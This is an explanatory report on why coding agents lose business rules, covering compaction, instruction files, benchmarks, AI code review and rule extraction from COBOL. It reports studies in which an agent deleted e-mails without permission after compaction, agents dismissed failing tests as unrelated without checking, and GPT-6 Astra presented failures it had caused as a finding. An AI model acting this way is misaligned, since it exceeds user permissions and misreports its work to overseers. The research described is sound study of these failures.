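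The study covered one program, and the agent had one attempt at each feature, with no chance to correct its work after feedback. Alves and colleagues also didn't have people rewrite the same features, and people lose rules in rewrites too. On the other hand, an agent translating a program has good reason to copy a condition it doesn't understand, while an agent given the ticket to simplify the fee code has a reason to delete it.

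*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) found a similar split when a coding agent operated business software. The agent created orders and invoices almost as well as a person would. But in tasks with complex constraints, it sometimes dropped a rule before it began working out a solution, or assumed it had completed the task because its code ran.

### Programs larger than the context window

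In a large system, an agent can also miss a clear rule because it never opens the right file. At ten tokens a line, a program of two million lines comes to 20 million tokens. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists context windows of about one million tokens for three models from early 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 400,000 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The program is 20 times as large as the bigger windows and 50 times as large as the smaller one. Programs on this scale are not unusual. The core of the shopping mall software alone has 819,000 lines, which at that rate would fill a one-million-token window eight times. The window also has to hold the agent's instructions, the output of its commands and its own reasoning.

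The agent therefore has to retrieve the parts it needs, usually by searching for words and opening the files that match. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found that only Aider builds a ranked map of the repository. The map lists functions and other named parts of the program in order of relevance to the current conversation. Several others load a folder's written instructions when they open a file in that folder.

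Any of these methods can miss the exemption for group K. Suppose the code for reminder letters also mentions the exemption but calls the late fee a "surcharge". A search for "fee" won't find that code. A search for "K" might, but the agent would first need to suspect that K meant something. A programmer who worked on the reminder letters last year might remember the exemption.

Agents don't build up that kind of memory by working on a program. In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang draws on experience with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and writes that language models have to rediscover everything about a system each time they run. An agent loses what it learned about the fee code when a run ends, unless the agent or a person saved it in a file. ezyang concludes that the human team has to maintain the shared understanding of what the system should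 do.

Models can also perform worse as the context window fills. Research from 2024 found that models made poor use of information in the middle of a long text, and a 2025 report found that accuracy fell as the input grew, even when the input contained the relevant information. Developers call this context rot, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives it as a reason for agents to shorten their context before the window is full.

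Newer results suggest a smaller effect, at least at moderate context lengths. Salle and colleagues shortened agents' context whenever it reached a set size, which they varied between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same at every setting. If context rot were severe at these lengths, agents with longer contexts should have done worse, unless the benefit of being interrupted less often cancelled it out. The experiment used at most 38% of these models' windows, so it doesn't show what happens when they are nearly full.

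### What compaction leaves out

Most coding agents start compaction when the context window is 90% to 95% full, and the model itself usually writes the summary that replaces the earlier conversation. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reprints the instruction that OpenAI's agent Codex uses, which is to be concise and to include progress, decisions, next steps and "important context, constraints, or user preferences".

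Summaries often omit the constraints anyway. Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild a program from its behaviour under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The losses add up because the model writes each summary from the previous one, so a rule missing from one can't reappear in the next. Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for the older GPT-5.3-Codex.

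The same researchers looked at 44 real sessions between developers and coding agents and extracted 269 instructions that developers gave before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, such as "don't touch the group K condition". Salle and colleagues suggest that a model's summary keeps the information needed to continue the task, and that prohibitions are lost because an agent can continue without them.

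*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much heavier losses. Summaries kept only 17% of the constraints that the researchers had inserted into long conversations, and no more than 28.6% of those that occurred naturally in requests to coding agents. Most of the summaries came from small open models, and many of the test conversations were unrelated exchanges joined together, which probably makes a single instruction easier to lose. In one set of conversations, the best summaries kept about 90% of constraints from 10,000 tokens of text but far fewer from 100,000. The 81% from real sessions is the better guide for a developer using a leading model, though a company that runs a small model to save money could see a figure much closer to 17%.

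A lost constraint doesn't always lead to a violation. Wang and colleagues tested how often it does by telling an agent to suggest e-mails for deletion but not to act without permission. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. When a user told it to continue afterwards, it deleted e-mails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number from 30 to 13, so the agent still sometimes disobeyed the instruction when it was in its context.

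Agents on standard benchmarks seem to cope well with compaction, and Salle and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. The goal in a benchmark stays fixed and the agent's work is on disk, so the agent can reread its files to recover most of what the summary left out. It can recover the group K condition this way as long as the condition is still in the code. But if a developer explains the contract in conversation and the summary omits the explanation, the agent can't recover it from any file.

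Compaction also works better for some questions than for others. Salle and colleagues cite a test in which an agent using compaction scored 70.5 on finding facts on the web and 0.1 on a task whose answer depended on almost every line of a long text. A question like "Which of our programs treat group K differently?" is closer to the second task.

### Instruction files

Developers write instruction files, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, so that they don't have to explain everything again in each session. The agent loads these files when it starts. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes them as the agent's long-term memory. These files are an obvious place for a sentence about group K.

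Developers mostly use instruction files for other things. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one rule in 98.2% of projects' instructions, but the rules were most often about coding conventions, how to build the program and how the agent should work. Open-source projects rarely have contracts with customers, so companies' instruction files may look different.

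Two studies tested whether such files help agents complete tasks, and neither found a clear benefit. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) compared four coding agents with and without the files. Success rates rose slightly with files written by developers and fell slightly with files written by language models, but both differences could be due to chance. Both kinds of file made the work longer and more expensive. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) detected no improvement in correctness in three Python projects, though it could not rule out an improvement of up to 10 or 15 percentage points.

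These results are weak evidence about old business rules, because both studies judged the agents by whether they solved the task. A line such as "group K pays no late fee, by contract" won't help an agent fix an unrelated bug. It helps only when a ticket touches the fee code, and a benchmark measures that benefit only if one of its tests covers group K. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* also reports that agents generally followed the instructions in the files, and recommends limiting the files to specific information that the code doesn't contain, which would include the contract with group K.

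Agents don't always follow instruction files. *ContextCov* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure: the model may ignore the relevant instruction while writing code, or it may copy a pattern from the surrounding code that contradicts the instruction.

The opposite problem arises when an instruction file is out of date. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), agents mostly follow an outdated file even when they have read code that shows the project has changed. The paper's explanation is that developers train models to give instructions priority over anything they read through a tool, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of them. The file counts as an instruction, but the code is read through a tool. In a test with two agents on 40 projects, the researchers added one sentence telling the agents to trust the code wherever the documentation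 contradicted it, and the agents then followed the code in nine out of ten choices.

That sentence is good advice for coding conventions but risky for business rules. If an agent deletes the group K condition while the instruction file still says that group K is exempt, the file is right and the code is wrong, but an agent given that sentence will follow the code. A company could limit the sentence to matters of style and have agents report any conflict over a business rule to a person.

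### Many changes in a row

Small risks accumulate in software that stays in use for decades. If an agent damages something in 1% of its changes, its chance of getting through 71 changes without damage is about 49% (0.99 to the power of 71). The benchmark in *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses start and end points in real projects that are 71 commits apart on average. Twenty models developed these projects over up to 20 rounds of work. Most got through fewer than a quarter of the projects without a regression, meaning a change that causes a previously passing test to fail. Only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half.

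*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models scoring over 80% on isolated tasks reached at most 38% when each task started from the results of their earlier work. The models kept adding features at a steady pace but didn't prevent regressions in existing code. Both benchmarks date from early 2026, and Chen and colleagues found that each company's newer models consistently did better than its older ones.

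In the most recent study, *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Agents built each feature in two to ten stages, adding to their own code without being told whether the previous stage had worked. Across all agents, 62.7% of first stages passed the hidden tests, but only 28.5% of complete features did. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, the figures were 83.6% and 49.3%.

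The main reason was the agents' own earlier mistakes, not regressions. Agents passed the tests for new behaviour in 70.2% of stages that followed a success and 22.6% of those that followed a failure, and after a failure they didn't notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time. Among the runs whose finished feature worked, just 3.3% had broken older behaviour that the tests covered. If we also count runs in which the new feature failed, Claude Opus 5.5 broke older behaviour in 5.5% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra in 20.5%.

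Context limits played a smaller part. Stages with a compaction had success rates five or six points lower than similar stages without one. The gap between short and long specifications was similar, at 6.4 points. These are only correlations, and the long specifications started at 8,000 words, a tiny fraction of a modern context window. Still, they suggest that not checking earlier work causes more of these agents' failures than running out of context does.

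In the FeatureArc results, when an agent's own final tests failed, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it in 321 of 367 cases. It had checked this by running the same test on the original code in only 23 of those cases. So even if a company has a test for group K, an agent that deleted the exemption and saw the test fail might well dismiss the failure in the same way.

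In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks twice, once starting from code by the project's developers and once from the agents' own earlier changes. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work. This disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, but only a third of the inherited versions did. Agent-written code is apparently no harder to build on than other code if it works. The projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and each sequence had only three changes.

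All four benchmarks rely on tests to detect damage. If an agent deleted the group K condition, none of them would record a regression, because no test covers it. Agents may therefore lose more rules than the benchmarks' regression rates show. The shopping mall study found so many missing rules because an engineer who knew the program had listed them by hand.

### The Ariane 5 failure

People also carry old assumptions into new settings. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The inquiry board traced the failure to navigation software reused from the Ariane 4. The software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can't hold numbers above 32,767. The value never reached that limit on the Ariane 4, but the Ariane 5 flew a different path that pushed the value over it, and the navigation system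 shut down.

The engineers had known that such conversions could fail. They protected some values but deliberately left this one unprotected, because on the Ariane 4 it couldn't grow too large. The board found no justification for that decision in the source code. The code that failed served no purpose on the Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

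They kept old code whose justification no longer applied, whereas the agent in the late-fee example deleted code whose justification still did. A rule to keep everything is therefore no safer in general than a rule to delete whatever looks useless. In both cases, somebody needed to know why the code was written that way.

### What larger windows, better search and memory can fix

A window of 20 million tokens would hold the whole two-million-line program. An agent would no longer miss rules by failing to open the right file, and it would rarely need compaction. This would be a real improvement, but a larger window doesn't help a model recognise `IdMarca > 0` as a rule. Alves and colleagues' agent lost 31% of the rules in code that filled only a small fraction of its window.

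Better ways of finding and delivering rules could help with that. Jiang and colleagues had an agent practise on a project by rewriting existing functions from a description and comparing the results with the originals. Where they differed, the agent wrote a note about what it had missed. The notes then appeared automatically whenever an agent worked on that function or on code connected to it, so the agent didn't have to know what to look for. Agents solved 16.7% more tasks with this method than with the best competing one. It would probably work well on the late-fee function. A practice version written from the general rule would charge group K, the original would not, and the resulting note might stop a later agent from deleting the condition.

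But such a note gives no reason for group K's exemption, and the same method would record a mistake in the original code as if it were a rule.

Memory can preserve what a person has told an agent. In the compaction experiments, Wang and colleagues kept the user's constraints in a separate list and attached it to every summary, which preserved over 90% of them. If the account manager explains the contract once, a lasting memory like this could include the explanation in every later session that touches the fee code. Like any instruction file, the explanation could become outdated, so somebody would have to correct it when the contract ends.

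*AgenTest* recommends putting machine-checkable rules into the tools that agents use, so that the rules apply whether or not they are still in the model's context. An invoicing function that blocks late fees for group K would have prevented the wrong charges, but the company has to know the rule before it can build that function.

None of these techniques can supply a reason that somebody knows but nobody has written down. The agent would have to ask, as programmers used to when they came across the letter K. A company could instruct the agent that, when it can't establish a condition's purpose, it must not delete the condition before asking a named person. This instruction is easy to add, but prohibitions are what summaries lose most often, so it belongs in a file that the agent reloads after every compaction. It also works only if the named person knows about the contract.

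## What AI code review checks and what it cannot know

By the time the agent opens its pull request, the tests have passed, so review is the company's last chance to keep the group K exemption. The reviewer is often another language model. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which draws on data from 22,000 developers, found that AI agents review 25% of pull requests, up from zero in Faros' previous report. These reviewers find many kinds of faults, but they work from much the same files as the agent that made the change, and those files don't include the contract with group K.

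### What the reviewer receives and returns

A reviewer starts from the diff, a listing of the lines that a change removes (marked with a minus) and adds (marked with a plus):

```
- if invoice.days_overdue >= 30 and customer.group != "K":
-     invoice.add_fee(25)
+ if invoice.days_overdue >= 30:
+     invoice.add_fee(30)
```

An AI reviewer may also receive the pull request's description, some surrounding files, the ticket and the team's written instructions. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) sorts 16 review tools on GitHub by whether they examine a whole pull request, one file or one block of changed lines at a time. The model returns comments, usually tied to particular lines, and often adds a severity rating or a suggested correction.

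What the reviewer can find depends on what it compares the code with.

| Compared with | A fault this can reveal | The deleted group K condition |
|---|---|---|
| The code itself | The program adds the same fee twice | Not a fault, since the new code is consistent |
| A written requirement | The fee is still 25 euros, but the ticket says 30 | A fault only if the reviewer receives a document that states the exemption |
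| A rule nobody wrote down | None with certainty | The reviewer can ask about it but cannot know the answer |

In the last row, the diff shows that a condition was removed, so a reviewer that knows nothing about the contract can still ask whether the team meant to remove it. The company would save 3,600 euros a month if that question reached someone who knew the answer. But the ticket asked for simpler fee code, which gives the reviewer a reason to accept the deletion. When an agent rewrites a program from scratch, as in the shopping mall study, the reviewer has no deleted lines to ask about.

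### How many defects AI reviewers find

Researchers usually score a reviewer on precision, the share of its comments that point to real defects, and recall, the share of real defects it finds. A combined score called F1 is low if either is low. Suppose a change has ten defects and a reviewer makes eight comments, four of which point to different real defects. Precision is then 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is about 44%.

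*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on 150 samples. The models reached an F1 of 0.847 on synthetic pull requests but 0.066 on real ones. They also scored 15 times lower on large diffs than on small ones. This is a problem for teams that use coding agents, because Faros found that the average pull request grew by 51.3% as teams used more AI.

Part of the drop on real pull requests may come from the scoring. The list of defects in a real pull request usually contains only what people noticed, so a correct comment about anything else counts as a false alarm. Invented pull requests avoid this problem because whoever writes them knows every defect. The low score on real ones probably understates what the models can do, but it is hard to attribute all of a 92% drop to scoring.

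Getting several reviews of the same change may help. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 real, manually checked pull requests and found that merging several reviews raised F1 by up to 43.67%. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* found no gain from combining different models. Models also differ in how readily they comment. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested them over several rounds of review. Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 commented cautiously and missed many defects, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 struck a better balance. These models are well behind the leading ones at the end of 2026, so current reviewers may score higher.

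Figures for commercial tools look better but are harder to interpret. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports that in one benchmark the tool Greptile caught about 82% of bugs and its competitor CodeRabbit caught 44%, though Greptile raised more false alarms. In a different benchmark, CodeRabbit had the best F1 score, with a precision of about 49%. Osmani also reports that Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of findings from the company's own review tool as incorrect. But engineers can ignore a comment without marking it as incorrect, so this figure doesn't measure how often comments led to code changes. It also doesn't measure how many defects the tool missed.

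Checking a business rule means comparing code with a written requirement, and models can wrongly reject code that meets the requirement. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) collected over 700 short programming tasks, each with a description, a correct solution and a faulty one. They asked five models to judge whether each solution met its description without running the code. The models frequently rejected correct solutions. They misjudged more often when the prompt also asked them to explain the verdict and fix the code, perhaps because a request for a fix suggests that something is broken. Jin and Chen propose running tests on both the original code and the model's fix before accepting the verdict.

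Some of the five models, such as GPT-4o, are old, and a current model would probably reject correct code less often. The risk still matters to a company that gives its written rules to an AI reviewer. If the reviewer regularly reports violations of rules that the code follows, people will get used to dismissing its warnings, including the one about group K.

Like the benchmarks for coding agents, these evaluations can't cover rules that nobody has recorded, because they need a list of known defects.

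### Shared blind spots and self-preference

A company may well use the same model to write code and to review it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether a different model would find more errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Song compared reviews by Opus 4.6, in a session without the original conversation, with reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models.

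A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by Claude, but one review by each model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from Claude having the same blind spots when it reviews its own work. The smallest Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, so a cheap second model may add little.

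Song also measured how often two reviewers found the same errors. Two Claude sessions both found 52.2% of the errors that at least one of them found. For models from different companies, the overlap was 37% to 46%. Two sessions of the same model do seem to miss the same errors more often than two different models do, but the difference is modest. The records for Claude's reviews are also weaker than the others because they don't include the model's raw output. Song discarded one run after finding most of its review comments word for word in the script that had created the files.

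A second model's opinion may become less useful as models improve. Song cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the more accurate models had more similar errors.

Osmani is more optimistic and describes a trial in which an engineer ran four commercial review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool and none by all four. Osmani concludes that teams should use reviewers that differ from one another. This may be right, but different tools also rarely raise the same false alarm, so the low overlap doesn't prove that they found different real bugs.

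A model may also judge its own work too favourably. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures, which its own token limit had caused, as a key finding about the models' abilities.

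Researchers have also tested for self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output over other models'. Early measurements often mixed this bias with real differences in quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers to a weak model's.

For code, *Style, Not Self* (2026) separated self-preference from quality by having several models judge the same pairs of solutions without knowing which model wrote each one. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's, 63.4% and 64.2% of the time. Much of the remaining gap came from a preference for documentation. When only one solution had a docstring (a short description inside a function), Claude chose that one 84% of the time. Once the researchers removed such surface features, they found no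 significant self-preference.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) likewise found that models share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If the same holds for code review, switching to another company's model won't remove a bias against human-written code.

Changing models helps even less with group K, because Claude, GPT and Gemini would all receive the same diff and files. One may be more likely to flag the deleted condition, but none can determine whether the deletion was right.

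### Review as a way to spread knowledge

Code review also spreads knowledge through a team. Osmani notes that teams used to learn how a system fits together by reading one another's changes, although nobody had designed review for that purpose. If a colleague reviewing the late-fee change asks what K means and gets the answer from the account manager, both the colleague and the author learn about the contract. When an AI reviewer asks and a coding agent responds by restoring the condition, the invoices are correct, but nobody learns about the contract.

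ezyang wants this second purpose to become the main one. Language models tend to write overly defensive code, for instance by checking for a situation that the rest of the system already rules out. When such code turns up in a colleague's pull request, ezyang could simply have Claude Code fix it, but comments on it instead so that the two people come to agree on what the system guarantees. Authors, in turn, should discard generated code that they can't understand before asking anyone else to read it. This advice comes from one engineer's work on PyTorch, and it depends on having reviewers who know the system and have time to explain it.

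Reviewers were short of time at the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The researchers followed 802 developers and found that the company reached the goal in the tenth month. The load per reviewer also doubled, so a reviewer working the same hours had half as long for each change, and the additional pull requests were larger than before. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did.

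Faros reports that the median time a pull request spends in review rose by 441.5% as teams used more AI. The figure comes from systems that track which stage a task is in, so it includes time when a pull request is open but nobody is looking at it. The increase therefore doesn't mean that people read the code more carefully.

Reviewers under this pressure may approve changes they have barely read. The record then lists an author and an approver, and the rest of the team may assume that both can explain the change, though perhaps neither can if an agent wrote it. Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code" when reviewing an agent's pull request. Even a conscientious reviewer may learn less than an author used to. Balepur and colleagues found that students learned less from carefully reading an agent's changes than from writing the code.

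### The figure on merges without review

Some changes get no review at all, and articles on AI coding often say that such merges are up 31%. The number comes from the Faros report, for which Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. It found a 31.3% increase in "PRs merged without any review". This is a relative increase, and Faros presents it without a starting level. It could mean, for example, that the share of unreviewed pull requests rose from 10% to 13.1%, or from 2% to 2.6%.

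The label is also unclear about whether Faros means the number of unreviewed pull requests or their share. Faros writes that code enters production without oversight "at a meaningfully higher rate", which suggests the share. If Faros means the number, part of the rise reflects more merging. Merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%, so the unreviewed share would have grown by only about 13% (1.313 divided by 1.162).

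The 31.3% figure may be too low in one respect. Faros counts a review by an AI agent as a review, so the figure leaves out changes that only an AI has reviewed. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, paddo (2026) writes that a third more changes now reach production "having been read by nobody", but since AI review has grown from nothing to a quarter of pull requests, the number of changes that no person has read may have risen by much more.

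Osmani attributes the rise to reviewers being unable to keep up with the volume. That is plausible, but Faros measured a correlation, and other things also changed at these companies over two years. Faros also has an interest in the subject, because it sells tools for tracking software development. It found that bugs per developer rose by 9% in one report and by 54% in the next, but Osmani describes this as a defect rate that went "from 9% to 54%".

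Merge rates don't measure how much human review code receives. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports a merge rate of 91.5% for Claude Code's pull requests on public GitHub, but warns that a high merge rate with few human reviews means that agents are merging their own work.

### Why people approve code they do not understand

A reviewer can read a change without understanding it. The computer scientist Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers working without AI on unfamiliar code have to understand it to make progress, so getting stuck shows them that they don't. Someone reviewing a generated change that has already passed its tests gets no such signal and has to judge their own understanding, which people are bad at doing. Spinellis cites experiments in which students thought they could explain how devices such as sewing machines and can openers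 worked, but found they couldn't when they tried.

Spinellis adds that faulty code from a language model is harder to recognise than faulty code from a person. People make mistakes for reasons such as slips, overload and misunderstandings, and a colleague who thinks differently may notice the error. A language model builds its output from likely next tokens, so its code tends to look right even when it is wrong.

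The first argument needs qualifying, because people who reviewed a colleague's code before AI had no objective test of their understanding either. The difference now is that the author may not have understood the code. Spinellis offers no measurements to support the claim about plausible code, but it is consistent with a survey by the software company New Relic, which paddo cites. Of 200 engineering leaders, 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human-written code at the time of review, and 78% reported more production incidents that they traced to it. These are opinions, and as paddo notes, the survey doesn't connect any reviewed change with a later failure. The late-fee change does illustrate Spinellis's concern, because the new version is shorter and reads naturally, and nothing in the remaining lines looks wrong.

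An AI reviewer's approval can make people even less careful. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check less oneself, can lead a person to accept a wrong suggestion or to overlook a problem because the system didn't report it. For example, a developer might not look at the deleted condition in the late-fee change because the AI reviewer had no comments.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe a broader phenomenon they call cognitive surrender, in which a person stops reasoning and adopts the AI's judgment as their own. In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven short problems designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

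Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half the problems. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

That percentage overstates the chatbot's influence because people often reach the same wrong answers by themselves, so accuracy is a better guide. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, so faulty advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Chatbot users were also more confident in their answers than people working alone (77% against 65%), even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. In later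 experiments, rewards and immediate feedback on each answer may have weakened the effect but did not remove it.

The experiment shows that people accept wrong answers from an AI, but not that they stopped thinking. Some may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing. Code review also differs from puzzles because developers know things about their own system that can help them notice a mistake. However, a participant could check the price of the ball with a little arithmetic, while a reviewer can't work out the purpose of the group K condition by reasoning alone.

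### The case for AI review

The best argument for AI review is that overloaded people often don't review changes carefully. As Osmani points out, an AI reviewer doesn't get tired by the thirtieth pull request of the day, when a person is least reliable. According to Osmani, Anthropic reported that its review tool raised the share of the company's own pull requests getting a substantive review from 16% to 54%. Before the tool, pull requests that didn't get one were often approved after a glance. An AI reviewer might at least flag the deleted condition in the late-fee change, which a person who only glances at the change may miss.

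Supporters also call AI reviewers consistent, which is true of their effort but less true of their findings. In Song's experiment, only about half of the errors found by two sessions of the same model were found by both.

AI review can also free people to consider what a change is for. Osmani has Claude Code or Codex sort incoming pull requests by risk, spends a few minutes confirming the ones that look safe, and reads the risky ones carefully. If a model has already dealt with duplicated code and missing error handling, a person can use the time to ask whether the company wants the change. Whether people do this depends on the company, since one that has just doubled its target for merged pull requests may prefer that they use the time to merge more.

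Sorting changes by risk can miss those that break business rules. A two-line change that simplifies a fee looks safe to anyone who doesn't know about the contract, so the model may assign it only a few minutes' review. Osmani concedes that a model rarely flags a requirement nobody thought to write down. A company can reduce this risk by having someone who deals with customers' contracts review every change to the fee code, however harmless it looks. This only requires a list of the parts of the program that carry out promises to customers, which is easier to write than a list of every promise.

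## What AI-written documentation recovers and what it leaves out

Few companies have a complete written list of their business rules, and a language model can now draft one from the code in minutes. These drafts are fairly accurate about what a program does but much less reliable about why, because the reason is often missing from the files and the model may generate a plausible one instead.

### Descriptions and invented reasons

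To document the late-fee function, a coding agent opens its file, searches for the code that calls it, and may also read the tests and commit messages. The model then summarises what the function does and often adds what it is for. Anyone can check the summary against the code, but the purpose may be a guess. The model might write any of these sentences about group K:

| Sentence | Basis | Verdict |
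|---|---|---|
| "Customers in group K are exempt from the late fee." | The condition in the code | Correct |
| "Group K is exempt because these are premium customers." | A guess about why companies favour some customers | Invented |
| "Group K is exempt because an old contract promises it." | No file | True, but a model could write it only by luck |

The invented explanation is worse than none because a programmer who reads "premium customers" has no reason to ask somebody about K, as they might if it were unexplained. If the company later closes its premium programme, that programmer may delete the condition as obsolete.

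The wording of AI-written documentation doesn't show which parts are guesses. Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* that a model can also assign a high probability to every word of a summary that completely misinterprets the business logic. These probabilities therefore don't reliably expose such errors.

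The files sometimes contain the true reason, as they did for the removal of ALPN, and a model could find it by searching old comments and discussion threads. Collecting scattered reasons in one place helps a team, but a model can do this only if somebody wrote them down.

### Extracting rules from COBOL

Such documentation is needed most in old systems, many of them written in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959 that banks and government agencies still depend on. According to *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (2025), programmers have often modified these systems extensively without help from the original developers. Replacing them is expensive. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent five years and $749.9 million on its migration.

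COBOL is also hard for language models. *CoSTAR* (2026) cites an estimate that it makes up 0.0186% of programming-language tokens, because companies keep much of their COBOL confidential. The little that is public lacks human-written summaries. A company can translate the code without documenting it first, but conventional translators tend to produce verbose code that programmers call "JOBOL". The company can instead recover the business rules first and write the new program from them.

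Suppose that the late-fee program has an older COBOL version:

```
IF WS-DAYS-OD >= 30 AND WS-CGRP NOT = "K"
    ADD 25 TO WS-INV-TOT
END-IF.
```

Extraction begins with dividing the program into pieces. Colombo and colleagues, who worked with the IT services company Infosys, found that summaries of single instructions were too wordy to be useful, while summaries of whole programs hid important details. They settled on summarizing one function or paragraph (a named block of COBOL code) at a time. When one paragraph calls another, the model also receives a short, vetted description of the called paragraph.

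The next task is to work out what the variables mean. `WS-CGRP` could stand for many things, but the program's data definitions may show that it holds the customer group. A wrong guess would spread to every rule that uses the variable.

The model can then state candidate rules. *From Code to Requirements* (Agrawal, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Java programs built at Cognizant, another IT services company. Conventional analysis tools first find the conditions, validations and fixed thresholds in the code. A model then turns each one into a sentence that states who is affected, under what condition and with what result. The sentence here might be "Customers outside group K pay a 25-euro fee once an invoice is 30 days overdue." *AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) also records the source lines and a confidence rating for each rule, so a reader can check the doubtful ones.

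Finally, experts confirm the rules, but Cognizant's system consults them mainly when its sources conflict and it can't resolve the conflict itself. The expert sees the evidence on both sides, a recommendation and a single question. The exemption for group K would probably never reach an expert, because no test or document contradicts it.

People also review the finished document. Agrawal and colleagues allow one hour for each service (a separately run part of a larger system). Their services averaged 115 rules each, which leaves about 31 seconds per rule. A reviewer may be able to compare a sentence with a line of code in that time, but not call the account manager. In *COBOL-Coder* (2026), experienced COBOL developers who assessed a specialised model still considered human oversight and knowledge of the wider system essential.

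### Missed and invented rules

Ahmed and Galib tested rule extraction on eight programs they had written themselves, seven for telecommunications and one for banking. They listed 106 business rules in the programs, and a system based on the small model GPT-4o-mini found 98 of them. Averaged over the programs, it found 92.3% of the listed rules, and 90.2% of the rules it stated were on the list. Three of the eight missed rules were thresholds inside nested conditions in one program. The system also stated 17 rules that weren't on the list, but the researchers judged these to be plausible readings of the code rather than inventions.

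These results are probably too favourable. GPT-4o helped draft the list of correct rules from the same code, and a person then edited the list, so it may lack rules that models tend to overlook. The longest program had only 310 lines. *The Code of Theseus* (2026) mentions a similarly limited method for writing user requirements from code, which handled fewer than 350 lines at a time.

Ahmed and Galib undertook the project because they had seen a translated telecommunications program that compiled correctly but had lost an exemption for suspended accounts that had been in use for fifteen years. Their system found a similar exemption in one of their test programs, so it would probably find the one for group K too. But a rule can still get lost after a model has documented it. The new programs that the system wrote from its extracted rules passed only 23% of the tests.

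*On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (Korn, Bartel and colleagues, 2026) checked whether a model invents rules when it writes requirements from code. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 114 requirements from the code of two programs, and evaluators judged that 7 of them (6.1%) were not in the code. The rate was 10.3% for a student project and 1.8% for a well-maintained messaging program. Models may invent more when the code is poor, though seven errors are too few to be sure. Poor code is often the code that most needs documenting.

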